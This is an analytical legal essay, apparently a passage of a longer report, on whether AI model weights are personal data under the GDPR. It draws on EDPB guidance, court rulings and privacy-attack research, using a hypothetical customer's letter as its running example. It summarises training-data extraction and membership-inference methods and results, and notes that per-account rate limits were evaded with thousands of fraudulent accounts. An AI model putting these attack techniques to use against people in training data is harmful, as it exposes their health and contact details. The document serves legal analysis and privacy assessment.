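If a test of the company's model recovers three letters out of 10,000, the EDPB's draft guidelines suggest that the model is personal data, although it seems odd to call a file with billions of numbers personal data because of three letters. As Brännvall and colleagues summarise the guidelines, data is anonymous only if the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant for every individual, and a technique can be successful even if it works against just one.

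Part of the oddity comes from asking whether the file as a whole is anonymous instead of asking whose data it contains. The three writers have personal data in the model. If the other 9,997 letters can't be recovered, the people who wrote them have nothing in the weights to access or erase, even though the file as a whole isn't anonymous. But nobody can be sure who belongs to which group, because the test may have missed some letters.

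Publication differs from the individual rights because the company can't publish only part of the model. It could remove three letters from a filing cabinet and open the rest to the public. But the weights that hold Anna's sentence also help the model write polite apologies, so anyone who receives that ability also receives the sentence. Requiring a legal basis for publication is therefore reasonable even if only three people are affected.

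It would be much less reasonable to let any of the three have the model deleted. *Governing machine learning models* compares the model to a database, which one person can't have erased entirely because it also holds other people's data. But this is a reason to limit the remedy, and the GDPR allows such limits. For example, a company can refuse an objection if it has compelling grounds. The argument that classifying models as personal data would have excessive consequences therefore counts against letting one person veto the whole model, but not against the duty to justify publishing it.

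The answer can also differ from model to model. According to Brännvall and colleagues, a trained model can lie anywhere between an aggregate statistic and a copy of the original records, depending on how much it retains. The EDPB therefore has authorities decide case by case. Hamburg's blanket answer is simpler for companies, which don't have to test a model to know their legal position, but it doesn't help the people whose letters a model reproduces.

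### What copyright courts have decided about weights

Courts have begun to rule on what weights contain, though in copyright disputes over songs and photographs. Deciding whether someone has copied a work raises the same factual question of whether a model holds its training data or only patterns drawn from it.

The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. According to Chambers' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*, GEMA argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o stored the lyrics in their parameters and could reproduce them almost identically. OpenAI replied that its models don't store specific texts but reflect statistical patterns, which is close to Hamburg's argument. The Munich court ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025. Hogan Lovells reports that the court found the lyrics "reproducibly contained" in the models and considered it irrelevant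 that they took the form of probability values rather than a plain copy. The court ordered OpenAI not to store the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany.

The Munich Regional Court accepted that the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining covers copying works to assemble training data. But it did not extend that exception to training the model itself (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*).

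The High Court in London had reached a different conclusion a week earlier. Getty Images, a photo agency, argued that Stability AI had infringed its copyright by distributing the image generator Stable Diffusion in the United Kingdom. It had dropped its claim about the model's training for lack of evidence that any took place there. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) quotes the judge, who described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" and said they had "never contained or stored an infringing copy".

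Neither ruling is final. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that OpenAI's appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, and that the same Munich court had just ruled largely in GEMA's favour against the music generator Suno, again subject to appeal. In the London case, Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty was taking its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Getty argues that an "infringing copy" need not be an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025). The Court of Appeal could accept that argument without finding that the model's weights contain any photographs.

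The EU's highest court may not settle the matter soon. Its first case on generative AI, brought by the Hungarian publisher Like Company against Google, includes questions about training. On 3 November 2026 Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the judges not to answer them. According to a press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he reasoned that there is no evidence that Google trained its models on the publisher's articles, and that training isn't an "online use" of them. The opinion still discusses training and the trained model itself, but the judges don't have to follow that discussion.

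The Munich court's answer to the argument about format is the most useful part of these cases for data protection. If lyrics can be in a model as probability values, so can a letter, which greatly weakens Hamburg's point about tokens. The order against storing the lyrics is also hard to reconcile with Hamburg's view that keeping a model on a server is legally irrelevant, although a copyright ruling doesn't bind a data protection authority.

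In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik criticises the Munich court for treating incidental memorisation during training as copying, which he thinks stretches the meaning of "reproduction". That objection matters less under the GDPR, because information about Anna's health relates to her by its content, whether or not the company meant the model to keep it.

The two laws differ in other respects. Copyright protects the way an author expressed something, so a model that paraphrased Anna's letter might not infringe any copyright in it, but would still reveal her illness. A copyright owner only has to show that the work is in the model, while data protection law also requires that someone could connect the information to a person. A model might reproduce a sentence about a rare illness exactly without identifying anyone, if the sentence contained no name, town or other clue.

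The cases also concern very different training data. Famous lyrics appear on many websites, so a model may be trained on them many times, but the company has one copy of Anna's letter. A model's ability to reproduce a hit song shows that weights can hold text, but it is weak evidence that they hold her letter.

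## The view that the answer depends on who receives the model

Veale and colleagues disagree with the Hamburg Commissioner about what a model contains. Other lawyers and regulators think resolving that disagreement would answer only part of the question, because data is personal only if someone can identify the person it is about. If the company's model completes a sentence about a late parcel with Anna's town and illness, a neighbour may recognise her, while a developer on another continent learns only that somebody is ill. On this view, the same model file can be personal data for the neighbour and anonymous for the developer.

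### Whose means of identification count

Whether a sentence is personal data depends largely on who counts as "another person" in Recital 26's test of the means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone. If the phrase covers anyone, a sentence about a woman that her neighbour can trace to her is personal data for everybody who holds it. If it covers only people who might realistically get the sentence and trace it, the sentence can be personal data for one holder but not for another.

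The Court of Justice largely adopted the second reading in *EDPS v SRB*, the September 2025 case about the coded comments sent to Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor had argued that pseudonymised data is always personal data because a key exists somewhere. The EDPB intervened in support and warned that a controller could otherwise take data outside the law by sending it to a firm that lacked the key.

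The Court rejected that argument in its judgment, which the legal database Lexploria reproduces. The comments were still personal data for the SRB, which held the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor attribute the comments to people in other ways, such as by cross-checking them against other information. The Court reasoned that the recital's references to cost and time would be pointless if pseudonymised data were personal for everyone in every case. It added that the law can't impose duties that require identifying people on an organisation that can't identify them. It did not decide whether Deloitte met the conditions.

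In answer to the EDPB's warning, the Court also said that data that is anonymous for one holder can become personal when that holder passes it on. If nobody can rule out that the next recipient has reasonable means of identifying people, the data is personal for that transfer and for whatever the recipient does with it. Under an earlier judgment about vehicle data, it is then indirectly personal for the sender too. Anna's company therefore can't defend publishing a model by pointing out that its own staff see only numbers.

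The second reading is commonly called the "relative approach", the name used in Chiara's *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach* (2025). The Court of Justice's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), states only that coding may prevent identification "depending on the circumstances of the case". The name fits the ruling on Deloitte better than the rule on onward transfers, under which one recipient's ability to identify people can determine whether the data are personal for the sender as well.

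### The standard for models in Opinion 28/2024

The EDPB had applied Recital 26 to AI models nine months before the judgment, in Opinion 28/2024. It said that models designed to provide data about the people in their training data, such as a model that mimics one person's voice, cannot be anonymous. Other models can be anonymous if the likelihood that someone extracts those people's personal data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood that someone obtains it through queries, deliberately or not.

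Both likelihoods must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average is not enough. The EDPB hasn't given a figure for how far above zero an insignificant likelihood can be, and Brännvall and colleagues say measurement can't settle how much risk to one person is acceptable. France's supervisory authority, CNIL (2026), has produced a decision chart in which developers assess each type of personal data in the training set. The GDPR applies to a model that sometimes reveals illnesses, even if it never reveals addresses.

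Under the Opinion, an authority might reach different conclusions about a model that only employees can use and a public one, which an unknown number of people can attack with unknown methods. But the developer must also consider people who were never supposed to have the model. It must take direct access to the weights into account even if it plans to give users only the model's answers.

The burden of proof is on the developer. If an authority can't confirm from the developer's documentation that the measures were effective, it can find a breach of the accountability principle, even if Anna hasn't extracted her own sentence from the model.

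### Two ways to assess anonymity

After the Court rejected its argument in *EDPS v SRB*, the EDPB adopted the Court's approach in its draft Guidelines 02/2026. Under the draft, an organisation first decides for whom the data is meant to be anonymous. It then identifies the "relevant entities", the people and organisations that could contribute to identifying someone. Those with no realistic access to the data and no connection to anyone who has it are not relevant entities.

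The EDPB's list of possible entities includes rogue employees, neighbours, investigative journalists, unethical companies, foreign intelligence agencies and cybercriminals. digidata's *Anonymisation After SRB*, a newsletter article that broadly supports the guidelines, complains of "adversarial sprawl", meaning that an organisation can always imagine one more determined attacker. The EDPB does say that not every entity matters in every case. The complaint is fair for a dataset in a locked-down research facility, but weaker for published weights, which everyone on the list can download.

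An organisation using the contextual approach separately assesses each entity's means of identifying people. It may overlook something, such as a dataset that one recipient already holds, and wrongly conclude that the data is anonymous. An organisation using the simplified approach ignores the differences between entities and assumes that if a means is reasonably likely to be used, somebody will be able to use it. It may then treat data as personal even though no actual recipient could trace it to anyone. The EDPB suggests starting with the simplified approach and turning to the contextual one if a possible method of identification appears.

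A company whose model passes under the simplified approach can rely on the result, but the approach is not a second legal standard, so Anna can't prove a breach merely by showing that a model fails. She would have to show that someone who has the model, or might get it, could identify her. This difference nearly disappears for published weights, and Brännvall and colleagues consider the simplified approach the natural choice for anything that anyone might obtain.

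### The three criteria

Both approaches use the same three criteria. They are easiest to see in an ordinary table, such as one that lists the company's letters by town, month, product and any illness mentioned, but leaves out names.

The table meets No Record Isolation if no combination of values in it is unique to one person. It fails if only one row has Anna's town and her illness. No Linkage, as digidata summarises it, concerns whether someone can connect a record to another record about the same person in a different dataset. A patients' association that prints Anna's name, town and illness in its magazine would make that possible. The EDPB thinks data recorded nowhere else, such as answers to an opinion survey without demographic details, is likely to pass this test. The table fails No Inference if someone can use it to draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion about a person.

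Data that meets all three criteria counts as anonymous. Data that fails one may still be anonymous, but the organisation has to investigate further. A unique row doesn't identify Anna unless someone can use it to distinguish her from other people and treat her differently. The advisory firm Grant Thornton warns clients in its *July Data Protection Newsletter* that they can't assume they are safe after one failure. This is accurate, but it doesn't mean that the data must be personal.

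A model usually has no rows to isolate or link, so No Inference matters most. A conclusion is specific if it concerns a single identifiable person. It is meaningful if using it could affect that person's rights and interests, it relies on the data under assessment, and nobody could have reached it from general knowledge or facts about the wider population. In the EDPB's example, someone might conclude from the statement "Green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green. That conclusion is specific but not meaningful, because it is only a guess based on what most people like.

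If the model outputs the name of Anna's illness because her letter was in the training data, that conclusion about her is specific and meaningful. Ideally, the company would trace how the model produced it. If the company can't, the EDPB suggests comparing the model with a version trained without her data.

Membership inference can be enough to fail this criterion, even though it recovers none of the letter's content. In the EDPB's example, someone works out from a supposedly anonymous dataset that Alex was in the original data, which came from a rowing club, and so learns that Alex is a member. Anna's presence in the data would count in the same way if it revealed her diagnosis. If the company sells garden furniture, it is hard to see how her presence would affect her rights and interests, so it might not be meaningful. The criterion is therefore narrower than the argument from *Nowak*,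 under which the fact that she was in the data would be personal data however trivial.

Knowing that someone is in the data can also make it possible to learn something else about them. Another EDPB example is a chart of diagnoses grouped by sex, year of birth and part of the postcode. A neighbour who knows those details about Anna can look up the right group, but can't learn her diagnosis from it without also knowing that she is in the data.

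One exposed person is enough, because protecting people well on average doesn't help the person whose illness is revealed. But in an EDPB example, an attempt to infer the salaries of everyone in a large organisation doesn't count as successful when only one is right and the attacker can't tell which. Similarly, if the model produces an illness for every customer and only Anna's is correct, a stranger has learned little. If the model is noticeably more confident about Anna, or a membership test confirms that her letter was in the training data, the stranger can pick out the correct answer and this defence no longer holds.

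### Skills, laws and contracts

The EDPB interprets "means" broadly. In one example, a company's business partner can't carry out a re-identification technique itself but could easily hire a firm that can, so the technique counts as a means. Brännvall and colleagues infer that a company has to consider any published attack that a recipient could run or have someone else run. The EDPB also warns against relying on a recipient's lack of motivation, since motives change and people sometimes identify others by accident. It expects AI agents to make existing techniques cheaper and faster.

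This limits Arga e Lima's 2025 argument for assessing models contextually. According to Brännvall and colleagues, Arga e Lima accepts that models memorise personal data but considers a model anonymous for parties that lack reasonable means to extract it. A clinic that installs the letter-writing model without such means would then have no GDPR duties over the weights. That is sensible in one respect, because the clinic couldn't find Anna's data in the weights if she asked for it. But if the clinic could hire someone to run a published attack, it has the means, and its own inability to identify her protects her less if it passes the model on.

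Illegal means of identification don't count under *Breyer*. The EDPB accepts this because it assumes that people generally obey the law, but it allows evidence to the contrary, such as that nobody enforces the ban, that people gain by breaking it, or that people have broken it in similar situations. In its example, a media company shares data with a public authority. Only records on the company's servers could reveal who the data is about, and breaking into those servers is illegal, so the data is anonymous for the authority. But criminals abroad might intercept the data, and it isn't anonymous for them, because the servers have outdated security and similar companies have been hacked. The company decides to improve its security and test again.

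That assumption doesn't extend to a contractual ban on identifying people, and Anna, who never signed the contract, may have no way to enforce the ban. The EDPB says contracts can only complement technical measures, and should be reliable, verifiable and enforceable. CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) likewise says that, for models, contractual guarantees do not replace anonymisation of the training data or protective techniques during training.

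digidata agrees that a contract alone can't make data anonymous, but argues that the EDPB undervalues arrangements that combine contracts with access restrictions, logging, audits and sanctions. This objection has some force for a partner that runs the model in an environment the company can inspect. It has very little for open weights, where a clause in the licence forbidding identification would have none of those controls behind it.

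### Anna's letter in three forms of release

Suppose the company removed names before training but kept the letters. It finds that the model, given Anna's town and a few words about a late parcel, usually continues with the name of her illness. Her neighbour knows about the parcel. The table also includes, for comparison, a partner that receives the weights under contract.

| Form of release | Relevant entities | Status for the company | Status for recipients |
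|---|---|---|---|
| In-house use | Staff, cloud provider, possible intruders | Personal data | Personal data for a cloud provider acting on the company's behalf |
| Query service with rate limits | Users, people to whom they pass answers, possible intruders | Personal data | Depends on what users know and can obtain |
| Weights shared under contract | Partner's staff, later recipients, possible intruders | Personal data | Possibly anonymous if the partner can't identify anyone and won't pass the model on |
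| Open weights | Anyone | Personal data | Personal data for anyone with the means to identify her |

If the company keeps the weights in-house, it can trace the model's sentence back to the letter in its archive, so the weights are personal data for the company, just as the coded comments were for the SRB. They are also personal data for its cloud provider, even though the provider can't identify anyone. Under the EDPB's guidelines, data that a firm processes on another organisation's behalf are assessed from that organisation's perspective, because controllers could otherwise avoid the GDPR by outsourcing. For a partner that decides for itself how to use the model, the assessment depends on the partner's own means of identifying people.

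The company might try to change this by deleting the letters and the related customer records. The EDPB describes a research institute that assesses a table of patients' diagnoses after deleting the original data. It considers its own members, accidental recipients, hackers and public authorities. It concludes that people who know the patients are extremely unlikely to obtain the table, even after a leak, and that its members never dealt with the patients. Anna's company can make the first argument about her neighbour, but it can't make the second about its own staff, because some of them answered her letter and may remember it.

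The model is probably least dangerous to Anna when the company uses it in-house, yet there it is clearly personal data, because the company knows who she is. The classification determines who has duties and doesn't measure her risk of harm.

The EDPB accepts that, with proper security controls, access to data is a reasonably likely means only for authorised users. If the users of a rate-limited query service are 30 furniture dealers in another country, the company can argue that none of them knows Anna or has any realistic way to find her. That argument is weaker if anyone can open an account, because the users could then include people who know her, such as her neighbour.

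Rate limits slow down a stranger who has to try thousands of prompts to find something private, but they do less against the neighbour, who already knows the town and the parcel and may need only a few attempts. Even the stranger can get round a per-account limit by opening many accounts. Brännvall and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic of campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, to build imitations of a model. That is roughly 670 exchanges per account, so a fairly strict limit on each account might not have stopped them.

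Brännvall and colleagues observe that the EDPB's guidelines don't specify whether to assess the weights or the answers when deciding if a service is anonymous. If the test applies to the weights, the service may not count as anonymous because of information that no user can reach. If it applies to the answers, a provider could present a service as anonymous even though the model behind it would reveal a great deal to an intruder. Brännvall and colleagues would assess the answers together with the controls on how users obtain them.

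CNIL offers a workable solution by separating the model from the system built around it. Anyone assessing the model has to consider direct access to the weights. Even if the model isn't anonymous, its use may fall outside the GDPR if the system robustly protects against extraction, but the provider must always test the system with attacks. Under this approach, the company would keep its duties over the weights, while a furniture dealer might have none over data it can't extract. The company couldn't use the dealer's status to justify publishing the same weights later.

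Once the weights are published, anyone may be a relevant entity, including the neighbour, Anna's employer and a journalist. The Court of Justice considered a similar situation in *OC v Commission*, which concerned a press release about an unnamed person. Journalists were the intended readers, so the Court took account of what investigative journalists could find out, including by searching online. For Anna, the neighbour's knowledge is enough, because he can download the model and type in what he knows, without limits or filters.

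The weights are therefore personal data for the neighbour, and also for the company, because it made them available to him. The company would have to justify the publication under the GDPR even if it had deleted every letter. A developer abroad who knows nobody in Anna's town might still regard its copy as anonymous if it uses the model only to draft its own mail. If the developer builds the model into a public app, the weights could be personal data for the developer too, because somebody who knows Anna might use the app.

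If the company's tests had found no sentence like Anna's, the form of release would affect how strong that evidence was. An authority might accept fairly limited testing for a model that only ten employees can use. If the company published the weights, it would need evidence covering people it can't identify, who may have information it doesn't know about.

### Keeping track of a status that can change

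A model's status can also change over time. The EDPB expects identification to become easier as techniques improve and more information becomes available. If the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, the data counts as personal again, and controllers are accountable for what they do with it from then on. Suppose someone publishes a method in 2029 for recovering Anna's sentence from weights that the company reasonably judged anonymous in 2027. If the company has published the weights, every organisation that downloaded them might then hold personal data without realising it.

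The EDPB recommends safety margins for contextual assessments and wants organisations to allow for reasonably foreseeable developments in technology. Brännvall and colleagues point out that a margin helps against an attacker with more information or computing power than expected, but may not help against a better method. They also find it unclear whether the simplified approach covers attacks that are still unknown. The EDPB calls periodic reassessment good practice but, as digidata points out, doesn't settle how often to reassess, who is responsible after a model has changed hands, or what to do if the original data is gone.

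Recipients may not know whether the GDPR applies to their use of a model, even when they first receive it. CNIL warns that it may apply even if the provider considers the model anonymous. If a provider claims that a system built on a non-anonymous model falls outside the GDPR, CNIL recommends giving users enough documentation to check the claim. For a model that the provider considers anonymous, CNIL describes sharing the analysis as good practice. A hospital that downloads the letter-writing model could run attacks on it, but without the original letters it would struggle to tell a real diagnosis from an invented one. The company has or had the letters, but it also has a commercial interest in finding that its model is anonymous.

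These difficulties arise from letting the answer vary by recipient. A rule that every model trained on personal data is itself personal data would be easier to apply, but companies would then gain no legal advantage from making a model safer. digidata's *Context Is Not a Loophole* similarly argues, about data in general, that if anonymisation becomes too unattractive, organisations will go on using personal data under "heavier, messier, and more opaque compliance structures". For models, the chance to escape some duties could encourage a company to use differential privacy or remove health details before training, but it could also encourage the company to leave the model as it is and look for customers who don't know Anna.

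## How much personal data can be recovered from released models

The dispute about what a model legally contains would matter less to Anna if nobody could extract her sentence from it. Researchers have tried to recover training data from many kinds of released model and have obtained anything from an entire novel to almost nothing. The amount depends largely on how often the text appeared in the training data and how much the attacker already had.

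### Personal data in scraped training sets

Developers who scrape the web may have little idea whose data they hold. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion links to web images with their captions. They downloaded a random 0.1% of it in April 2025, searched it with software and checked the hits by hand.

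The researchers found passports, driving licences, birth certificates, US social security numbers and credit cards with their security codes. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and the caption gave the child's full name and condition. The researchers also matched 168 résumés to real people with an online presence, which implies at least 136,000 such résumés in the full dataset. Some of the résumés disclosed a disability or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

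The dataset's compilers had tried to blur people's faces. Hong and colleagues estimate that the blurring tool missed at least 100 million images of real faces, although most of those faces were small. Anyone who downloads the images can also switch the blurring off. About a fifth of the links no longer worked by the time of the audit, some because the website now refused access. But the captions remain in the dataset, and people who downloaded the images earlier may still have them.

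The audit doesn't show which companies trained models on CommonPool, since developers often keep their training data secret. Hong and colleagues also point out that personal data in a training set won't necessarily leak from a model. Measuring how much leaks requires extraction experiments.

### Extracting contact details

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had shown by 2021 that language models could output passages of their training text. Hong and colleagues report that researchers later extracted training data from ChatGPT, including personal details, and got the image generators Stable Diffusion and Imagen to produce near-copies of training pictures. These studies showed that extraction was possible but did not establish how common it was.

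Some recent experiments measure how much personal data an attacker can extract without targeting anyone in particular. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model with six billion parameters, produced an average of 374 different email addresses from its training data in 5,000 queries that named no one. The addresses came from the Enron emails, the published correspondence of a collapsed energy company. The researchers counted only addresses they could find in the training data, because language models readily produce plausible fake ones.

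An attacker who already has part of a document can target a particular personal detail. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the training data of Pythia, a family of open-weight models. They gave each model the text that came just before a detail and checked whether it reproduced the detail exactly. The model with 6.9 billion weights reproduced 13.6% of the details, or about 66, and the smallest, with 160 million weights, reproduced 2.7%. Longer training also increased the share.

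Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, think that such tests exaggerate leakage. A model given someone's full name may guess the email address by joining the name to a popular provider. They tested three multilingual models on email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages, and measured how much of each answer was already in the text they supplied. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, completed about 1.1% of the email addresses and 0.2% of the phone numbers. In the successful cases, the supplied text contained most of the answer. For example, many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by a digit or two.

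When Luo and colleagues counted only cases where the supplied text revealed less than half the answer, the success rate fell to nearly zero. With strong enough hints, the models also completed contact details that were not in their training data, so those successes can't have come from memorisation.

The objection is sound for email addresses but applies less to Anna's illness. Nobody can guess a rare diagnosis from a name and a town, so if a model supplies the right one, memorisation is the more likely explanation. The same study is also reassuring for her, because the models almost never produced a detail that the hints didn't reveal. However, Luo and colleagues did not test fine-tuned models, the kind Anna's company is building.

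Luo and colleagues also asked their models for contact details without naming anyone. In 640,000 outputs for each type of detail, the largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers. The results were often generic, such as addresses beginning with "info@". GPT-J produced more than twice as many real email addresses in 5,000 queries. Much of this difference may be because the same employees write to one another throughout the Enron emails, and repeated text is easier to memorise.

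### Extracting long passages

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books. They cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens (word fragments). For each passage they calculated the probability that a model given the first 50 tokens would produce exactly the next 50:

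$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1})$$

Here $z_t$ is the token at position $t$, and the formula multiplies the model's probabilities for each correct token. The product shrinks quickly, so a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would reproduce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if $p$ was at least 0.1%, or about one success in 1,000 attempts.

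Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights. Passages it would reproduce at least half of the time cover 43% of the first *Harry Potter* book, and passages it would reproduce at least 1% of the time cover 91%. Cooper and colleagues got the model to produce a nearly perfect copy of the whole book, starting from its first few words. For the much less famous novel *Sandman Slim*, such passages covered less than 0.4% of the book at every probability they reported.

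To check that these weren't lucky guesses, the researchers ran the same test on books published after the model's training. They extracted nothing except copyright notices and popular quotations. In one of those novels, the likeliest of about 62,000 passages had around a one in 10 quadrillion chance of being generated. Luck is therefore not a serious explanation for the *Harry Potter* result.

Anna's letter is more like *Sandman Slim* than *Harry Potter*, because *Harry Potter*, like the song lyrics in the Munich case, is quoted all over the web. But her company would train its model on a small set of letters, probably several times, and the experiment doesn't cover that.

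### Membership inference on language models

A membership attack gives each record a score, with a higher score indicating that the record was more likely in the training data. Researchers usually summarise the attack's success as the AUC, the probability that a random member of the training data scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Luo and colleagues tried eight methods on passages containing email addresses, and the average AUCs were all between 0.5 and 0.6.

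Those methods need fairly little compute. Stronger ones compare the target with reference models, some trained with the record in question and some without it. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 such models, with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, to test how well an attacker with a very large computing budget could do. When they trained the target with the usual single pass through the data, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It did not rise steadily with model size, and a model with 85 million weights was more exposed than one with a billion.

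Repeating the training data raised one model's AUC from 0.57 after a single pass to 0.80 after ten. This puts Anna at greater risk, since fine-tuning usually involves several passes. Cost also protects her less, because fine-tuning a copy of a large language model on a few thousand letters is cheap, while few attackers can afford to train even one copy from scratch.

The attack that requires more computation also works better on image classifiers. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025), which describes Meta researchers' tests of their auditing tool, reports an AUC of 0.61 when the attack used reference models trained with and without the record, and 0.53 for a less computationally demanding version that used only models trained without it.

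Hayes and colleagues then examined the 1,000 records that their attack had flagged most confidently. Of these, 713 were in the training data. Extracting even the easiest of the 713 would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An outsider may therefore be able to tell that a model's training data included a text without being able to make the model produce it.

### What a flag would reveal about Anna

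Half of the records that Hayes and colleagues tested were in the training data. In real life the share may be far smaller, and this greatly affects how much a flag is worth. Suppose an attack flags 5% of members and only 0.1% of non-members. If $b$ is the share of candidates who were in the training data, the probability that a flagged person is a member is:

$$\Pr(\text{member} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.05\,b}{0.05\,b + 0.001\,(1-b)}$$

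With 10,000 candidates, this gives the following results.

| | 1% of candidates are members | Half of candidates are members |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 5 of 100 | 250 of 5,000 |
| Non-members flagged | About 10 of 9,900 | 5 of 5,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 34% | About 98% |

Suppose the company sells equipment for people with one particular condition, so being in the training data reveals the diagnosis. A data broker runs the attack on 10,000 people, of whom 1% are customers who wrote to the company. Because so few of the 10,000 are customers, a flag on Anna is more likely to be wrong than right. But if her employer has seen one of the company's parcels on her desk and already thinks there is about an even chance that she is in the training data, the same flag comes close to proof.

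The broker's result could harm Anna even though it is probably wrong. It raises the estimated chance that she has the condition from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3, and an insurer might act on that. The ten or so people flagged by mistake could suffer too, although their data was never in the model.

The attack also misses 95% of members, so it would most likely not flag Anna. Her employer would then learn almost nothing, since the estimate would only fall from 50% to about 49%. Both the broker and the employer would also first have to obtain or guess her letter.

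The attack from Hayes and colleagues looks weaker after the same correction. When half of the candidates were members, about 71% of its most confident flags were right. If it flagged members and non-members at the same rates as before, but only 1% of candidates were members, about 2.4% of those flags would be right.

### Models of movement and faces

Specialised models can retain far more about the people in their training data. In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) audited seven models that predict where a person will go next, using phone and location records from Shanghai, Shenzhen and an urban area in Japan. They trained each model on 2,000 three-day routes and compared the probability it assigned to each real route with the probabilities it assigned to realistic alternatives from people with similar habits.

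A model that had memorised nothing should place about 10% of the real routes in the top tenth of such a ranking. One simple neural network placed 22% there with the Shanghai data, 67% with the Shenzhen data and 89% with the Japanese data. The least accurate of the seven models showed the strongest memorisation on the Shenzhen data, so low accuracy does not ensure privacy.

The people most exposed in the Shenzhen data were those with regular routines. In text, an unusual detail such as Anna's illness is especially at risk, and a developer can often remove it without making the model much worse. But a movement model has to capture people's habits to work, so its developer can't simply delete the sensitive part. If Anna goes from home to the same clinic every morning, that habit helps the model make predictions and also reveals something about her health.

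Kouam and colleagues also simulated attackers who knew the first hours of a person's route, or only the person's home. The attackers generally needed fewer attempts to recover the rest of the route, or to find the person's workplace, when the model had memorised the route more strongly. This link was clear in the Shanghai data but weaker elsewhere. The models were trained on only 2,000 routes, so they may have memorised more than a commercial system trained on millions would.

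Bouras and colleagues got much weaker results from models that generate artificial routes, even with full access to the weights. Their membership attack reached an AUC of 0.70 on one model but stayed at about 0.5 on the other three.

Wen and colleagues compared ten reconstruction attacks on image models and found that none reproduced the training pictures exactly. For celebrity photographs, when the model had been trained on more pictures, the attacks recovered what the training faces had in common and less about any one person. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick which of six reconstructions looked most like the original photograph, each made from a model trained on a different number of pictures. For one of the better attacks, GPT-4o picked the reconstruction from the model trained on 1,000 pictures 45% of the time, and the one from the model trained on 20,000 pictures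 3% of the time.

### The case that the risk is exaggerated

In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues that most attacks are less effective in practice than the research literature suggests. He objects that European rules treat releasing a model as if it were nearly as risky as releasing the data itself. This could push developers towards differential privacy, which he says can reduce a model's accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

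His argument about membership inference uses the example of an attacker, Alice, and her neighbour Neil. Alice knows Neil's age, job and postcode, and an attack indicates that a record with those details was in the training data. Unless the data covered the whole population, the record may belong to someone else who shares those details, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If the data did cover everyone, Alice learns nothing by finding him in it. She might still hope to learn his income from the matching records, but if there are several with different incomes, she can't tell which is his.

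He adds that a convincing attack should work on an accurate model that isn't overfitted, give reliable answers and require a reasonable amount of resources. In a review he wrote with two colleagues, no attack on classifiers and similar models met all these conditions.

The argument about Neil works well for tables with a few broad columns. It is much less convincing for a letter, because only Anna wrote hers. It also requires Alice to be certain, which is a strict test. The EDPB asks whether the likelihood of identification is insignificant, and a 34% chance that someone has a particular illness is hard to describe that way.

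Domingo-Ferrer also considers how an attacker might use membership inference to learn something new by testing possible values one at a time. Anna's neighbour could take what he knows of her letter and test it with each of 100 illnesses. Only one version is real, so the share of true candidates is again 1%. If the attack performs as in the table, a flag is right about a third of the time, but the attack has only a 5% chance of flagging the real illness. This supports his view that such attacks are a poor way to discover a secret.

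Property inference means trying to learn something about a training set as a whole, such as whether an image generator's data consisted mainly of pictures of white men. Domingo-Ferrer argues that this may embarrass the developer but reveals little about any individual. He makes an exception for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. If one phone's data consists of its owner's health measurements, a property of that data is a fact about the owner. This seems right, but Anna's company isn't training its model that way.

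He compares reconstructing an unknown record to guessing a cryptographic key. A record with 64 bits of information has about 18 quintillion possible values, far too many to try one by one. Some attacks avoid this search by working backwards from the adjustments made during training, but someone who has only the finished model doesn't have those adjustments. Without the original data, an attacker also has no objective way to tell whether a reconstruction is real.

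Guessing a key is a poor comparison for extracting training data when the model's own predictions guide the search. Trying every possible sequence of 50 tokens would be hopeless, but Llama 3.1 70B continues many passages of *Harry Potter* correctly about half the time. Domingo-Ferrer accepts that models sometimes memorise training data, and he describes prompting a model for it as guessing. That description is fair when the attacker has to supply the answer, but the model generated these passages itself.

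His point about verification is stronger. The tests on newer books suggest that an attacker can recognise a memorised passage if it is long enough, because the probabilities are so different. A single word, such as the name of an illness, provides much less evidence, so an attacker would still be somewhat unsure of Anna's diagnosis even if the model produced it.

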